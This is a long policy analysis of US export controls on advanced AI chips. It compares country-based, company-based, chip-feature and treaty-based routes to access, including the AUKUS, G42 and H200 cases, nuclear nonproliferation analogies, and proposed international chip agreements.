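The reward is also small for close partners, since BIS presumed that it would approve their licences anyway. In October 2024 it amended the regulations to reflect new entries for Denmark and Finland and changes to Japan's. BIS estimated in *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) that the update would save 50 submissions. In April 2025, BIS's *§ 740.24 Implemented Export Control (IEC)* (2024) still referred to the table of 17 September 2024, which did not include the later entries for Norway and the Netherlands.

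### Freedom from US law as a reward

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) extended US law to more foreign-made chip-making tools bound for China, with two exemptions. One covers companies that ship from 33 named countries. The other, for the more advanced tools, covers companies that ship from any country with equivalent controls of its own. Neither is open to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country.

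The Netherlands is one of the 33 exempt countries, so a toolmaker there needs no US licence under the new rule to send an advanced machine to China, though it still has to follow Dutch law. A toolmaker in Malaysia would need one for the same machine unless Malaysia adopted equivalent controls.

European governments and companies had wanted this kind of freedom for decades. When a panel from the National Academies visited five European countries in 1990, nearly everyone it met objected to US control of re-exports, and some saw it as a threat to national sovereignty. The academies' earlier study had identified relaxing that control as one of the few inducements the United States could offer.

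The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it exempted the 33 countries in its *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024) because their governments belong to multilateral export control bodies and have the legal authority to control the most important tools. BIS presumably expected these governments to use that authority, but the exemption does not require them to. By the definitions used here, the 33 countries are therefore a fixed list with published reasons, while the exemption for equivalent controls is compliance-based. The list was still in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* in March 2026.

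Favorable treatment for one product did not guarantee it for another. About six weeks after exempting the 33 countries, BIS put 17 of them, including Poland, in the middle tier of the AI Diffusion Rule. South Korea and Taiwan made the top tier for AI chips but were not among the 33. The two rules dealt with different risks, and a government that can stop its toolmakers from supplying China may still have little idea where imported chips go.

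### The "comparable" standard for Australia and Britain

The broadest recent test applies to arms. AUKUS is a defence partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A US law of December 2023 required the State Department to exempt each of the other two partners from much of its arms licensing if that partner met two conditions. According to Crowell & Moring's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Amendments to Implement the AUKUS Exemption*, a partner needed a system of export controls comparable to the American one and had to give the United States a comparable exemption in return.

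Before the decision, Australia introduced new controls on re-exports, services and sharing technology with foreign nationals. The State Department announced on 15 August 2024, four months later than expected, that both countries had passed, according to Radio Free Asia's *US approves AUKUS defense sharing deal* (2024). The department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) put the exemption into effect, and the department made it final, with changes, in December 2025.

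Canada was previously the only country with such an exemption. In 2001, after Canada had improved its system, the State Department announced a significantly broader Canadian exemption, which shows that better controls can earn wider access. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, also describes an older route under section 38(j) of the Arms Export Control Act. A country can get an exemption if it signs a binding agreement requiring it to set up controls "at least comparable" to American law, regulation and policy. This route combines treaty-based and compliance-based access.

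The AUKUS test covers a country's whole export control system, which makes it more demanding than a comparison of technical thresholds. However, it is open only to a fixed list of two countries, Australia and the United Kingdom. Japan would not qualify even if it adopted every one of Australia's reforms.

Even for a country that qualifies, the exemption does not cover technologies on the Excluded Technologies List. Qualifying can also mean adopting rules that discourage innovation, and the United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS assessing defence trade control reforms in Australia and the United States* urges Australia to copy as little as possible of those parts of the American rules.

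| Test | What a government must show | Law or results |
|---|---|---|
| Third Country Cooperation, from 1984 | Five elements of export control | Both, but officials judged them privately |
| IEC exception, September 2024 | The same technical thresholds as the United States, item by item | Law |
| Exemption for 33 countries, December 2024 | Membership of multilateral bodies and authority to control tools | Law |
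| Exemption for equivalent controls, December 2024 | Equivalent controls on advanced chip-making tools | Law |
| AUKUS exemption, August 2024 | A comparable system and a matching exemption for the United States | Mainly law, with some judgement of how the system works |

### What Malaysia would have to show

Checking only whether a country has an export control law is a reasonable shortcut when the main worry is the country's own producers. If Italy bans the export of a quantum computer, the few Italian companies able to make one will probably obey. But AI chip smugglers in Malaysia are already breaking US law, so a Malaysian law against the same shipment would not stop them by itself. It would give Malaysian officers the power to open crates, demand records and seize servers, and a test for AI chips has to establish whether they use that power.

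In the 1980s CoCom officials grouped Malaysia with Singapore and India as countries that applied few if any export controls. By 2025 Malaysia was one of the smuggling hotspots that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy named, and it is now among the destinations for which BIS requires a licence. CoCom's five elements could be adapted to such a country.

| CoCom element | Law that Malaysia would need | Results that it would need to show |
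|---|---|---|
| Import certificates and delivery verification | Importers register each controlled chip by model, serial number and final owner | Registered arrivals match the sellers' shipping records |
| Control of re-exports | A permit for every controlled chip that leaves, including chips inside servers, in transit or in free-trade zones | Chips in the country match arrivals minus permitted departures |
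| Control of home-made goods | The same permits for servers that Malaysian factories assemble, and identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power | Data centres can say who their large customers are and who owns them |
| Cooperation in checks | A right for inspectors to enter data centres and warehouses at short notice | Most requested inspections take place on time, and inspectors find the chips |
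| Enforcement cooperation | Penalties larger than the profit from smuggling, and power to share evidence abroad | Police follow up most leads from foreign governments, and some cases end in convictions |

Customs data would need the most work. A shipment declared as "servers" may contain no controlled chips or several thousand, so ordinary trade statistics are of little use. In 1991, the National Academies suggested closing a similar gap in European records by adding a marker to standard trade documents to show that a shipment contains controlled goods. For AI chips, the declaration would also have to state the model and number.

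With that information, the government could keep a running balance of chips. Suppose 20,000 controlled chips enter Malaysia in a year, exporters get permits to send 3,000 abroad, and owners report scrapping 500. That should leave 16,500 of the year's arrivals in the country. If owners and inspectors can account for only 15,900, 600 are missing, or 3% of arrivals. Bad record-keeping may explain some of the gap. But a government that reports the balance every year, and can explain most of the gap, has given much better evidence that its controls work than one that has only passed a law.

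A test for governments should compare the number of inspections completed with the number that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) or another government requested. At present, the company often bears the consequences of a missed inspection. BIS keeps an Unverified List of foreign buyers whose legitimacy it could not confirm, and it explains that a buyer can be listed because its own government failed to schedule a visit. The test would shift some of the consequences to that government, which is fairer to a company that was willing to be inspected.

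**Prosecutions** are the easiest result to misread. A country may have no cases because it has no smuggling or because it isn't looking for any, while a high number may reflect good policing or a lot of smuggling. It helps to compare prosecutions with the number of leads received from abroad. If two countries each prosecute six smugglers in a year, but one received eight foreign leads and the other sixty, the first has far more prosecutions per lead. This measure still depends on the quality of the leads, so it can support a judgement but should not decide a grade by itself.

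Control of domestically made goods is the element that has changed most since the 1980s. CoCom worried that Austria or Singapore would make its own versions of controlled products. Malaysia has no rival to Nvidia, but its data centres can sell remote access to advanced chips. A country could pass all the physical checks and still provide China with a lot of computing power, unless its law also covers rental.

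Malaysia would also have to keep its thresholds up to date. BIS changed its own in 2023 to prevent workarounds, and a country that had copied the 2022 thresholds would no longer have matched them. Malaysia could adopt each American change automatically, but then, like countries outside CoCom, it would have no vote on the rules its companies had to follow.

A government can change its laws within months but needs at least a year or two to build a record of enforcement, so graded rewards, like those under section 5(k), would work better than a single pass mark. The government might get faster licence decisions once its law is in force, larger quantities after a year of reliable chip counts, and licence-free trade after several years of good results. Each reward would have to be valuable enough to justify the effort of earning it, and it would have to be revocable.

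The United States is in a stronger position to run such a scheme than it was in the 1980s. Buyers could then turn to other Western suppliers, but buyers of AI chips now have few alternatives, so losing access would be a real penalty. The problem Taiwan posed in 1989 remains, however. American companies with large investments in Malaysia, such as the one Oracle planned, are likely to lobby against a downgrade. If Malaysian officials expect the lobbying to succeed, they have little reason to pay for inspections.

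## How can a company earn access by its conduct?

If access to chips depends only on a government's record, even a careful data centre company can lose it because of failures it cannot fix, such as customs officers not inspecting shipments. In October 2024, BIS let data centre companies qualify on their own conduct by extending the validated end user programme to them. Before that extension, the programme had covered only vetted sites in China and India. It began in 2007, according to Capacity Media's *What is the impact of export control regulations on US data centres?*

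### The data centre programme of 2024

BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let data centres apply for validated end user status in any country where AI chips needed a licence, except the embargoed countries in group D:5. For a Saudi company to be approved, its government had to assure the US Commerce and State departments that the company would use the technology safely and securely. The company had to list its current and likely customers, disclose any dealings with organisations on US blacklists, and explain how much computing power each use would need. It also had to describe its guards, its cybersecurity, its suppliers and its rules on who could enter the building or log in.

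Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments then reviewed the application. They looked at whether the company had obeyed US export law and would admit American inspectors. They also considered the host country's export controls, so weak controls there could hurt the application of a company with a good record.

A successful applicant got a letter listing the goods it could receive and the conditions it had to meet. BIS's examples of conditions included shutting out anyone who worked for a blacklisted organisation and limiting the computing power that countries of concern could rent. Every six months the company had to report which chips it held, when they had arrived, how it was using them and what each customer did with them. It could move chips between its own approved sites within the country but needed separate permission to send them abroad.

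These reports addressed the risk that a data centre takes delivery of servers and ships them on to China a month later. The next inventory should show that the chips are missing, or the next inspection should if the company lied about the inventory.

BIS expected about ten applications. The regulations list only the companies BIS approves, so outsiders can't tell how many applied. A company that was refused could still get chips under ordinary licences.

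Approving a site did not guarantee good conduct by the rest of the company. The list of validated end users that BIS reprinted in October 2024 included the Chinese subsidiary of Applied Materials. The parent company, a toolmaker, later paid a penalty for supplying a blacklisted Chinese buyer.

### Stricter terms in 2025, and then none

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule split the programme into universal approval for top-tier companies and national approval for middle-tier ones, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The allowances were large, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for much more in return. The 2025 conditions in the table come from BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*.

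| | October 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | The company describes its own security | No windows in server areas, and either constant patrols or alarms with a 15-minute response |
| Cybersecurity | A plan that follows US government standards | The controls that US agencies require for their most sensitive unclassified cloud data, with a yearly certificate from an outside assessor |
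| Ownership | Disclosure of ties to blacklisted organisations | No Chinese control or influence, and reports of Chinese stakes and loans, with an exemption for very small stakes in some listed companies |
| Staff | A personnel security plan | No unescorted access for anyone who has worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services |
| Suppliers | No prohibited vendors | No dependence on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies |
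| Chip reports | Inventory, uses and customers every six months | A count for each site every six months, including chips lost, broken, moved or resold |
| Host government | Assurances of safe and secure use | For national approval, an arrangement with the United States |

The rules on China also applied to Macau and the other D:5 countries.

The outside assessor was probably the most useful addition, because BIS would no longer have had to rely on the company's own account of its cybersecurity. But the assessor needed to have already certified a cloud provider at the same level, which would have left applicants with few assessors to choose from.

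Under the supplier condition, a company could prevent any diversion of its Nvidia chips and still fail the test because it depended on Huawei chips elsewhere in its business. Washington was using the test to keep Chinese equipment out of foreign data centres as well as to keep American chips out of China.

The arrangement between governments made the programme partly treaty-based. If either government withdrew, BIS could cancel the company's national approval, even if the company had met every condition.

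These conditions were never properly tested, because BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Holland & Knight, the November 2026 rule then removed the whole data centre programme. A local company in Malaysia now depends on its suppliers getting licences, however well it guards its chips. Conventus Law explains that companies in the United Arab Emirates can still ask BIS to add them to a list of approved buyers.

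### H200s for China, on conditions

In January 2026 BIS used a conduct test to loosen access for China, the country the controls were meant to restrain. The new rule (Federal Register, 2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000, which is too high.

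The seller has to certify that it meets conditions of three kinds:

- **American supply.** The chip is already on sale in the United States. Exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American customers. Total shipments to China and Macau stay at or below 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States tests a sample from each shipment there, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the seller stated.
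- **The buyer's conduct.** The Chinese buyer checks its customers, secures its building and keeps prohibited users from renting the chips. The application must also list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

The volume cap can allow large shipments to China. If Nvidia has shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, it can send up to 300,000 to China, a third of the combined total. By comparison, Tang and Tran cite an estimate that Chinese factories will make fewer than 500,000 H200-class chips in 2026. The cap should stop growing once American buyers move to newer chips, because it depends on their purchases of the same model.

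Most of these conditions do not depend on the buyer's conduct. A Chinese cloud company with excellent customer checks could still be refused because Nvidia had reached its cap or because American customers were waiting for chips. In explaining the rule, BIS also mentions neither assurances from Beijing nor US inspections of the buyer's data centre, although it wanted both from friendlier countries in 2024. The rule relies heavily on the seller to vouch for the buyer. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns sellers that a buyer's signed promise has not been enough in recent enforcement cases when other evidence pointed to a violation.

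BIS can consider a Chinese company's application for H200s in Beijing case by case, but it applies a presumption of denial to the same chips for the company's subsidiary in Singapore, even if the safeguards are identical. This makes some sense as a precaution against smuggling through third countries, but it gives the subsidiary no way to earn better treatment through its conduct.

The day before the rule took effect, the White House also announced a 25% tariff on imported chips in the same performance range, with exemptions for most uses inside the United States. A chip made in Taiwan has to enter the United States for testing before it can go to China, so it would normally incur the tariff. Morgan Lewis reports that the president linked the tariff to an earlier plan to allow H200 sales to China in return for 25% of the revenue.

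BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year as a result. These may not all lead to approvals or deliveries, because officials review applications case by case and can refuse a seller that meets every condition.

### G42 and Humain

Two Gulf companies got large approvals without going through a public test. The US Commerce Department authorised sales to G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, on 19 November 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Each could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. By CSIS's conversion, each company's limit is about 135,000 H100s, or 2.7 times the AI Diffusion Rule's national cap for a middle-tier country.

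The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them, and BIS was still discussing them with the companies at the time. In January 2026, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* recommended publishing the requirements.

G42 bases its assurances mainly on a set of safeguards for American chips that it calls a Regulated Technology Environment. Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026) calls it a "gold standard" and describes the safeguards as strict, transparent and jointly overseen with the United States. In July 2026, BIS cleared G42 and its cloud division, Core42, to receive chips without a licence. Core42 argued that the change would strengthen AI security, according to Combs's *US decision to raise UAE export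 status will strengthen AI security* (2026).

These claims come from the company and supporters of the deal, and there is much less independent evidence. The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) reports that on 8 May 2026, nearly six months after the approval, the Emirati ambassador to Washington announced that a first batch of chips had arrived. The delivery suggests that US officials were satisfied with the safeguards, but it does not show that the safeguards work. Outsiders would need to see the requirements and some inspection results to judge that.

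Good chip security may not have been the main reason for G42's easier access in July, either. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* attributes the change largely to Emirati military support, including dozens of airstrikes. It also reports that Democrats criticized the change because the Emirati official who controls G42 had helped arrange a $500 million investment in a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. The White House denied any conflict of interest.

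The approval will lapse in April 2027 unless BIS renews it or G42 and Core42 become American companies. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) gives 10 April as the deadline for becoming American, while Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* gives 6 April as the date of automatic expiry. In EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), export control experts said they had never seen such a requirement and did not know how a company could meet it. G42 might only have to register in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake to American investors. G42 said it would comply with all applicable requirements and declined to comment further.

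The clause's meaning is unclear, but it concerns G42's nationality rather than its conduct. G42 could account for every chip and still lose its approval because it remained an Emirati company.

### Who can afford to qualify

The best argument for testing individual companies is that it lets honest firms in suspect countries buy chips. The exporting government also gets customer lists and chip counts, which a country list would not provide.

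Much of the cost of qualifying is fixed. Suppose the assessor, guards, staff vetting and reports cost $10 million a year, whatever the size of the data centre. That adds $100 to the price of each chip for a company that buys 100,000 H100s a year, but $10,000 for one that buys 1,000, when the chip itself costs about $25,000. The real costs will vary, and a small site needs fewer guards, but the large company has a clear advantage. It probably also has lawyers who know US export law and a building that already meets most of the standard.

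BIS could let small buyers skip the test, as the AI Diffusion Rule did, but that would reopen the gap for shell companies.

### Testing the chip instead of the buyer

Putting some of the safeguards in the chip could reduce this problem, because the chip's designer would spread the cost over every unit sold. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes easier export terms for chips with approved security features. The designer would apply once for each chip model and would have to show that the chip could either confirm it had not moved to a forbidden country or become much less useful if someone moved or misused it. The feature would also have to be hard to remove.

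Burga would first tighten the small-order exception. In countries with a higher risk of diversion, such as India, Malaysia and Singapore, the annual limit for each buyer would fall from 1,700 H100s to 200. Chips with certified features would keep the higher limit. A smuggler who wanted 50,000 ordinary H100s would then need 250 shell companies instead of about 30.

That would leave a longer paper trail, but the extra cost would hardly matter to the smuggler. Burga says that a shell company can cost as little as a few thousand dollars. At $5,000 each, 250 shell companies would cost $1.25 million, while the chips would cost $1.25 billion. The lower limit would work only if sellers or officials noticed the pattern.

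The general idea has precedents. In 2016 BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard, and all the major American cloud providers now offer services that meet that standard. BIS also made national validated status depend partly on a company's ability to verify that its chips had stayed in the approved country.

Burga concedes that chip features would be harder to specify because some do not exist yet. Location checks could use functions that advanced chips already have, but other features could take years of research. BIS lacks the staff and expertise to test them, so he would make chip designers prove that their features work and have other agencies help BIS judge the evidence. That would save BIS money but leave it relying on tests that the designers run or pay for.

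Designers may also expect too little profit from certification. It would let a buyer order 1,500 more H100s a year, worth about $37.5 million. If 100 buyers used the whole allowance, sales would rise by $3.75 billion a year, which is less than 1% of Nvidia's annual data-centre revenue at its latest quarterly rate. A designer might well decide that this doesn't justify changing a chip it sells worldwide. A larger reward, such as licence-free sales to a whole country, would be more persuasive but would also do more damage if the feature failed.

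A customer, such as a bank in India, may not want a processor that a foreign company can slow down remotely, particularly if it thinks Washington could order the slowdown during a dispute. Burga's defence of location checks is fairly convincing, because they reveal only a broad area, tens to hundreds of miles across, and none of the customer's data. Remote throttling is harder to defend, because the ability to disable a smuggled chip could also be used against a lawful owner. Throttling could also drive buyers to other suppliers, one of the harms Burga hopes to avoid.

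He would not use these features to justify sales to China or Russia, because a determined state could defeat them. BIS was less cautious in January 2026, when it required no such feature for H200s going to China. Because the November 2026 rule has since abolished the small-order exception, BIS would now have to attach the proposal to another provision, such as a licence exception for certified chips going to Malaysia or Indonesia.

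### How long approval lasts

A company that invests in passing a test can later lose its approval, as happened under the older part of the validated end user programme. Samsung, SK hynix and Intel's former plant in Dalian had validated status for chip factories in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security removed all three from the list in its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*, which law firms were reporting by 2 September 2025. Suppliers needed licences again once the change took effect at the end of December, 120 days after publication.

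BIS had already removed three other companies from the programme in December 2024, according to Friedman and O'Casey (2024) in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*.

BIS mentions no breach by any of the three companies in its summary of the 2025 revocation. If there was none, they lost their status because American policy had changed, and better compliance would not have preserved it. Owners of chip factories are particularly exposed to such changes because they cannot move a factory in four months and need spare parts for as long as it runs. Owners of data centres are less exposed because they can keep using the chips they have, but they still need new ones to stay competitive.

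Approval has to be revocable, or a company could relax its safeguards as soon as it qualified. But BIS reserved the right to revise, suspend or revoke validated status, and not only for misconduct. A company that expects to lose its approval at the next change of policy has less reason to pay for guards and auditors. BIS could promise to withdraw approval only for stated breaches or in an emergency, but it would then have less freedom to tighten controls if it decided the policy itself was a mistake.

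## What would access by treaty require?

When BIS withdrew the validated status of Samsung's Chinese factories, Samsung had no agreement with the agency that it could invoke. A government negotiating an agreement with the United States can ask for terms that bind both sides, such as how long access lasts and what counts as a breach.

An access agreement can take three forms. A bilateral agreement is between one supplier and one buyer. In a club, supplier governments and the partners they choose adopt common terms. An open treaty admits any state that accepts its obligations. Nuclear trade uses all three, and a single reactor sale may have to satisfy each of them.

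| | Bilateral agreement | Club of suppliers and partners | Treaty open to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer promises | Whatever one supplier negotiates, such as no re-export without consent | The club's common rules | The same rules as other members of its class |
| What it receives | Eligibility for that supplier's goods | Trade with all the members | A general claim to peaceful trade and help |
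| Who verifies | The supplier, or an inspectorate both sides accept | The members, who check one another or share intelligence | An international inspectorate |
| What follows a breach | The supplier stops selling and may demand its goods back | The members stop selling, if they can agree to | The inspectorate reports it and governments decide on a penalty |
| Nuclear example | US section 123 agreements | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Non-Proliferation Treaty |

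### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 exchanges peaceful technology for inspections. A member without nuclear weapons promises not to acquire any and puts all its nuclear material under safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) system of accounts and inspections. In return, Article IV gives it a right to civil nuclear power and a promise of help from members that can provide it. Article III bars members from selling nuclear material, or equipment made specially for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards.

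Plant operators keep an account of their material, and inspectors compare it with their own measurements, seals and cameras. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly what a first bomb might take, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. If the account does not balance and the government cannot explain why, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council. The agency itself has little power to punish countries. Its board reported North Korea in 1993 after the country refused a special inspection. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

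The treaty did not cover states that never joined. In 1974 India, which had not signed, exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose common export guidelines are not legally binding. Since 1992 the guidelines have included full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply, so most buyers have to open all their nuclear facilities to inspectors, not just the one that uses the imported goods.

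Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act also bars American sellers from exporting reactors or fuel until the buyer's government has concluded a cooperation agreement with the United States. The law sets most of the terms. The buyer may not pass the goods on, or enrich or reprocess the material, without American consent. Safeguards continue for as long as the goods remain in the country, even if the agreement ends, and the United States can demand the goods back if the buyer tests a nuclear bomb or breaks its safeguards agreement. Congress reviews each agreement and can block it. An agreement only makes a country eligible, and each seller still needs an export licence.

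The United Arab Emirates accepted stricter terms in 2009 and gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its territory. It also secured a clause that lets it ask for better terms if Washington gives them to another country in the region. A chip buyer would be wise to ask for a similar clause, though it would make later concessions to other countries harder for the United States, because the buyer could ask for the same terms.

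A chip agreement with Indonesia could copy much of section 123. Indonesia would promise that controlled chips will not leave the country or change hands without American consent. Inspectors could count the chips for as long as they run. In place of the ban on enrichment, Indonesia would stop its data centres from renting large clusters to companies from embargoed countries. BIS would then presume approval for Indonesian buyers, but each seller would still have to apply. A careless reseller in Jakarta would therefore not qualify just because its government had signed.

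### The exception for India

India remained outside the NPT and tested weapons again in 1998. Neither US law nor the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines allowed ordinary reactor sales to India. But the George W. Bush administration wanted India as a partner, and India was a large potential market. India offered to separate its civil and military facilities, place 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection and continue its moratorium on tests. Congress changed the law in 2006. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from full-scope safeguards, and India and the United States signed a section 123 agreement the next month.

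The exception was useful because it gave inspectors access to reactors that India could otherwise have kept closed. But India kept its nuclear weapons and still received trade that other states had earned by giving up the right to have such weapons. Pakistan wanted similar terms and did not get them, but China continued to build reactors there, arguing that an earlier deal covered them.

If a large enough buyer can negotiate an exception to a chip treaty, other large buyers have a reason to wait for theirs, and the small countries that signed early will feel cheated.

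### How far chips resemble uranium

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) bases the comparison with nuclear controls mainly on supply. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Training an advanced model also takes a large building that uses a lot of electricity, which is about as hard to hide as an enrichment plant.

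The resemblance is weaker once the chips leave the factory. The world has roughly 440 power reactors, most of them run by states or closely regulated utilities. Nvidia sells hundreds of thousands of AI chips every quarter, many of them through middlemen. A government can make promises about its few reactors with some confidence, but to make the same promises about chips it has to police thousands of private owners. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) also concedes that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. H100s that an inspector finds in a bank are probably there for ordinary business, whereas highly enriched uranium in an unexpected place would indicate a problem.

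Unlike uranium, chips leave no radioactive traces that inspectors can pick up with a cloth, and people can use them over the internet. A chip treaty would therefore have to cover who rents chips as well as where they are.

The short life of chips is harder to judge. Belfield treats it as an advantage, because a country cannot stockpile chips that will be out of date in a few years, so a cut-off soon hurts. That helps if the aim is to keep a country behind the leaders. Suppose a country with 200,000 H100-equivalents breaks its agreement, and its rivals double their computing power every year. After three years, a rival that started level has 1.6 million. But the country still has most of its 200,000, which keep working as long as it has electricity and spare parts. If 200,000 were enough to train something dangerous, the cut-off would come too late. An agreement meant to prevent that would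 need controls before delivery or a way to disable the chips after a breach.

### Two proposals for a chip club

O'Keefe's proposal, which takes its name from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, has three commitments. Members would regulate the most advanced AI systems in their own countries to common safety standards. The members that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. All members would keep high-risk systems, and the chips needed to build them, away from non-members.

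Current US rules mainly require a buyer such as Malaysia to show that it can keep chips from reaching China. In O'Keefe's club, access would also depend on how Malaysia regulates the AI developers within its borders, so it could secure every chip and still be refused access. The United States would take on the same duty to regulate its own developers.

O'Keefe thinks governments are too protective of their AI industries to accept an international regulator. Instead, a central body would write standards for members to put into their own laws. To check compliance, the body's experts would carry out inspections, members would assess one another, and powerful members would also use their intelligence services. A government that did not comply would risk expulsion and losing access to advanced hardware and software.

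Benefit-sharing could take the form of cash, training, subsidised use of AI models or dedicated computing capacity. O'Keefe warns that a member might collect shared chips or model weights and then leave. Services therefore look safer than hardware as a reward, because a supplier can end a subscription the same day but needs the buyer's cooperation to recover a delivered chip. Remote access complicates export controls, but it would be useful here. But a buyer government may want its own chips precisely because nobody can switch them off.

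Belfield's **Secure Chips Agreement** is modelled more closely on Article III of the NPT. A new International AI Agency would set safeguards for advanced AI and judge whether countries met them. Members of the agreement could export large quantities of top chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. The agency could reassess a country that failed. Belfield puts these chips at less than 1% of all high-end chips, so most trade would continue as before.

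Belfield would build the agreement in four phases:

1. Chip companies record each transfer of a top chip in a registry, which could start with reports from only six firms: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Auditors check the records at random, and the last recorded holder of a missing chip is responsible for it.
3. Members require security features in new chips, such as location checks.
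4. Members withhold top chips from countries that stay out of the agency.

Exclusion comes last, when members can already see where chips go. That order is sensible, because a club that excludes countries before it can track chips will have trouble proving that those countries deserved it. It is also slow. Belfield notes that the IAEA settled its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, some thirteen years after its founding.

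Neither proposal settles whether China should belong. Belfield expects China to start outside, though the agreement would offer it a way to regain access, which a ban does not. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation* supports O'Keefe's idea but warns that excluded countries could form a rival coalition once they make their own chips. It therefore favors inviting states that may become technologically independent, even if they are not fully like-minded. The paper's reason for the United States to share its best technology is that China might otherwise make the offer first.

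### Counting chips to stop superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement that uses many of the same tools for a different purpose. It would halt work towards AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks, because Scher and colleagues think such AI could cause human extinction. The coalition would start with the United States and China, which US chip controls try to exclude.

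Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The ban's threshold would be a hundredth of the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling model weights. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility.

The limit is so low because advanced chips are so fast. An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the banned level, but only a week to reach the monitored one. The 50,000 H100s that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed Poland's unvetted buyers could together reach the banned level in under six hours.

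Under this draft, American and Chinese companies alike would have to put their chips under monitoring, even if they had spotless records, so chip tracking is not mainly a way to decide who may buy. Members would receive assurance that nobody else was building superintelligence, plus access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Non-members would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and possibly sanctions. If a state kept trying to build superintelligence despite these measures, the coalition could disrupt the project.

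Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist. Their draft still helps in judging the more modest proposals, because it shows how much more inspection a treaty needs if it aims to stop dangerous training everywhere, including by its own members. A treaty that only has to prevent chip transfers can leave ordinary data centres largely uninspected.

### Would a club hold together?

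The case for a chip club depends on four premises:

1. The members control the supply.
2. Access is worth more to a buyer than its commitments cost.
3. The members will see a breach.
4. They will exclude a government that commits one.

If one premise is weak, the treaty can fail to deter cheating even when the others hold. Suppose a government gains $500 million from letting its data centres serve forbidden customers, and would lose $4 billion if the club excluded it. If members notice half of all breaches and exclude one in five of the governments they catch, the expected cost of cheating is a tenth of $4 billion, or $400 million, so cheating pays. If they exclude half of those they catch, the expected cost rises to $1 billion and cheating no longer pays.

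**Control of supply** has the best evidence behind it. O'Keefe calculates that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines those chips require. The main objection is that exclusion gives China a reason to build its own supply chain. Belfield agrees, but thought in 2024 that an independent Chinese supply was years or decades away. That may be long enough for a club to form, but it is not clear that one could develop in that time if it took as long as the IAEA did.

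**The value of access** depends on what a country can get without joining. CoCom had little to offer Taiwan, which in 1989 bought American technology freely without any cooperation agreement. Most countries today can also buy AI chips without promising anything, so a club would have to restrict their access before it could offer to restore it. Wealthy buyers may find a private deal easier, as G42 and Humain did. O'Keefe expects competition from Chinese technological aid that comes with fewer conditions. Benefit-sharing is the answer to that competition, but it requires funding.

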